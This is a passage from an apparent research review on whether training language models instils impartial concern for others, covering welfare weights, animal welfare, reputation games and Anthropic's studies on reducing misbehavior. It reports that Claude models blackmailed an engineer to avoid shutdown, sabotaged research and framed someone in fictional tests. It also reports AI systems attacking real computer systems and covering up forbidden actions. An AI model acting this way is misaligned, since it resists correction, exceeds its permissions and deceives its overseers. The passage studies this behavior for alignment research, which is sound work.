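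The last point matters most, because a model with a welfare weight of 0.05 would be as likely as one with a weight of 1 to recommend an alternative that requires almost no sacrifice.

An impartial agent could also neglect animals because it underestimates what they can experience. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, found that safety fine-tuning reduces how much mind models attribute to animals, to a level below the human average. Suppose a model can give up 1 unit of payoff to provide an animal with 5, but believes the animal feels so little that it would gain only 0.8. Even with a welfare weight of 1, the model refuses. Developers who want a model's concern to reach animals therefore have to get right both how much it cares and what it believes animals can experience.

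### From giving advice to acting

The studies so far either trained a model by having it make choices and then tested its choices, or trained it on text and then tested what it wrote. A harder question is whether learning to talk well about right and wrong changes what a model does.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a study of this from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The researchers tried different training data to reduce this misbehavior. Dataset sizes are in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads.

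| Additional training data | Size | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is the most surprising because the model saw about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting nearly the same temptation and still gave in 15 percent of the time. Examples in which the AI also explained its reasons worked much better, even though the AI did the right thing in both sets.

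In the last set, the AI advised a person who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight. The AI had no decision of its own to make. Training on this set worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehavior rose to 19 percent.

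Training on dilemmas like the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did about as well on the test and best in the audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have missed the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas the animal documents had lost their advantage. But that later training rewarded harmless behavior, which the constitution documents also encouraged. The researchers don't claim that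 their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

These results concern misbehavior, not generosity, and a model can refuse to blackmail someone without caring about that person. The instructions that produced the most useful reasoning told the model to be transparent, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so a model trained this way might have learned to follow rules. In one answer after the advice training, the model objected that blackmail would violate the engineer's privacy, which refers to his interests, but also that resisting a legitimate decision would be wrong. None of the tests gave the model a chance to help someone by giving something up.

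Seven months later, in December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging assessment. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and described Claude and other AI systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents happened even though Anthropic had used its new methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5.

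The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training data transfer much better than others to the situations they tested, and they warned that other situations could still produce harmful behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) similarly found that fixes for ten problems, such as deception and flattery, carried over to an unfamiliar benchmark, behavioral audits and larger models. Researchers already knew how to measure those problems, but they don't yet have a measure of concern for others, so a developer couldn't easily tell whether that concern had transferred.

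### Why reputation alone teaches less

All four training studies found some transfer, whereas agents that learned from reputation gave less whenever they safely could. The experiments differ in what they rewarded, what data they trained on and what kind of model they used, and any of these could explain the gap.

The reward is the best supported explanation, because Tennant and colleagues changed it while keeping the model and the game the same. Their model defected when it was rewarded for its own points and cooperated when it was rewarded for both players' points. Training an agent on its own payoff also discourages private gifts once the agent can recognize them, even though these gifts would be the best evidence of impartial concern.

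Explanations in the training data also seem to matter. An agent in a reputation game learns only that giving was rewarded, and a selfish motive fits that experience as well as a caring one. When a model reads why an act was right, fewer motives fit. Kutasov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, since their two sets of similar dilemmas showed equally good behavior, but training on them had very different effects.

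Training on explanations can also spread selfishness. The selfish version of Lu and colleagues' model learned from worked reasoning and carried self-interest over to questions about cars. In a reputation game, an honest explanation for helping would be that others will help in return. A model that learned this explanation well might be quicker to notice when nobody will help in return.

Prior knowledge probably explains how concern can extend to beings that never appeared in training. Rosseau and colleagues' agents learned about each opponent separately, but a language model already connects animals with people and suffering with harm, so a few thousand documents could strengthen concern for both animals and people. Knowledge of kindness isn't enough to produce kind behavior, though. Piche and colleagues' models had it too, and they still became greedy when their own payoff was the only reward.

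None of these studies trained a language model on its own payoff in a game with reputations, or gave the same explanations to an agent without a language model's prior knowledge. We therefore can't say how much of the transfer comes from what the model already knew and how much from the training in these studies.

Part of the gap may also come from differences between the tests. The reputation agents gave up payoff whenever they helped. For the language models, the animal study graded written answers, the questions about cars asked for opinions, and the tests of Claude measured whether it avoided doing harm. A model could do well on these three tests with a welfare weight far below 1. The gap might shrink if helping a stranger used up something the language models needed, or if we could ask the reputation agents for their opinions.
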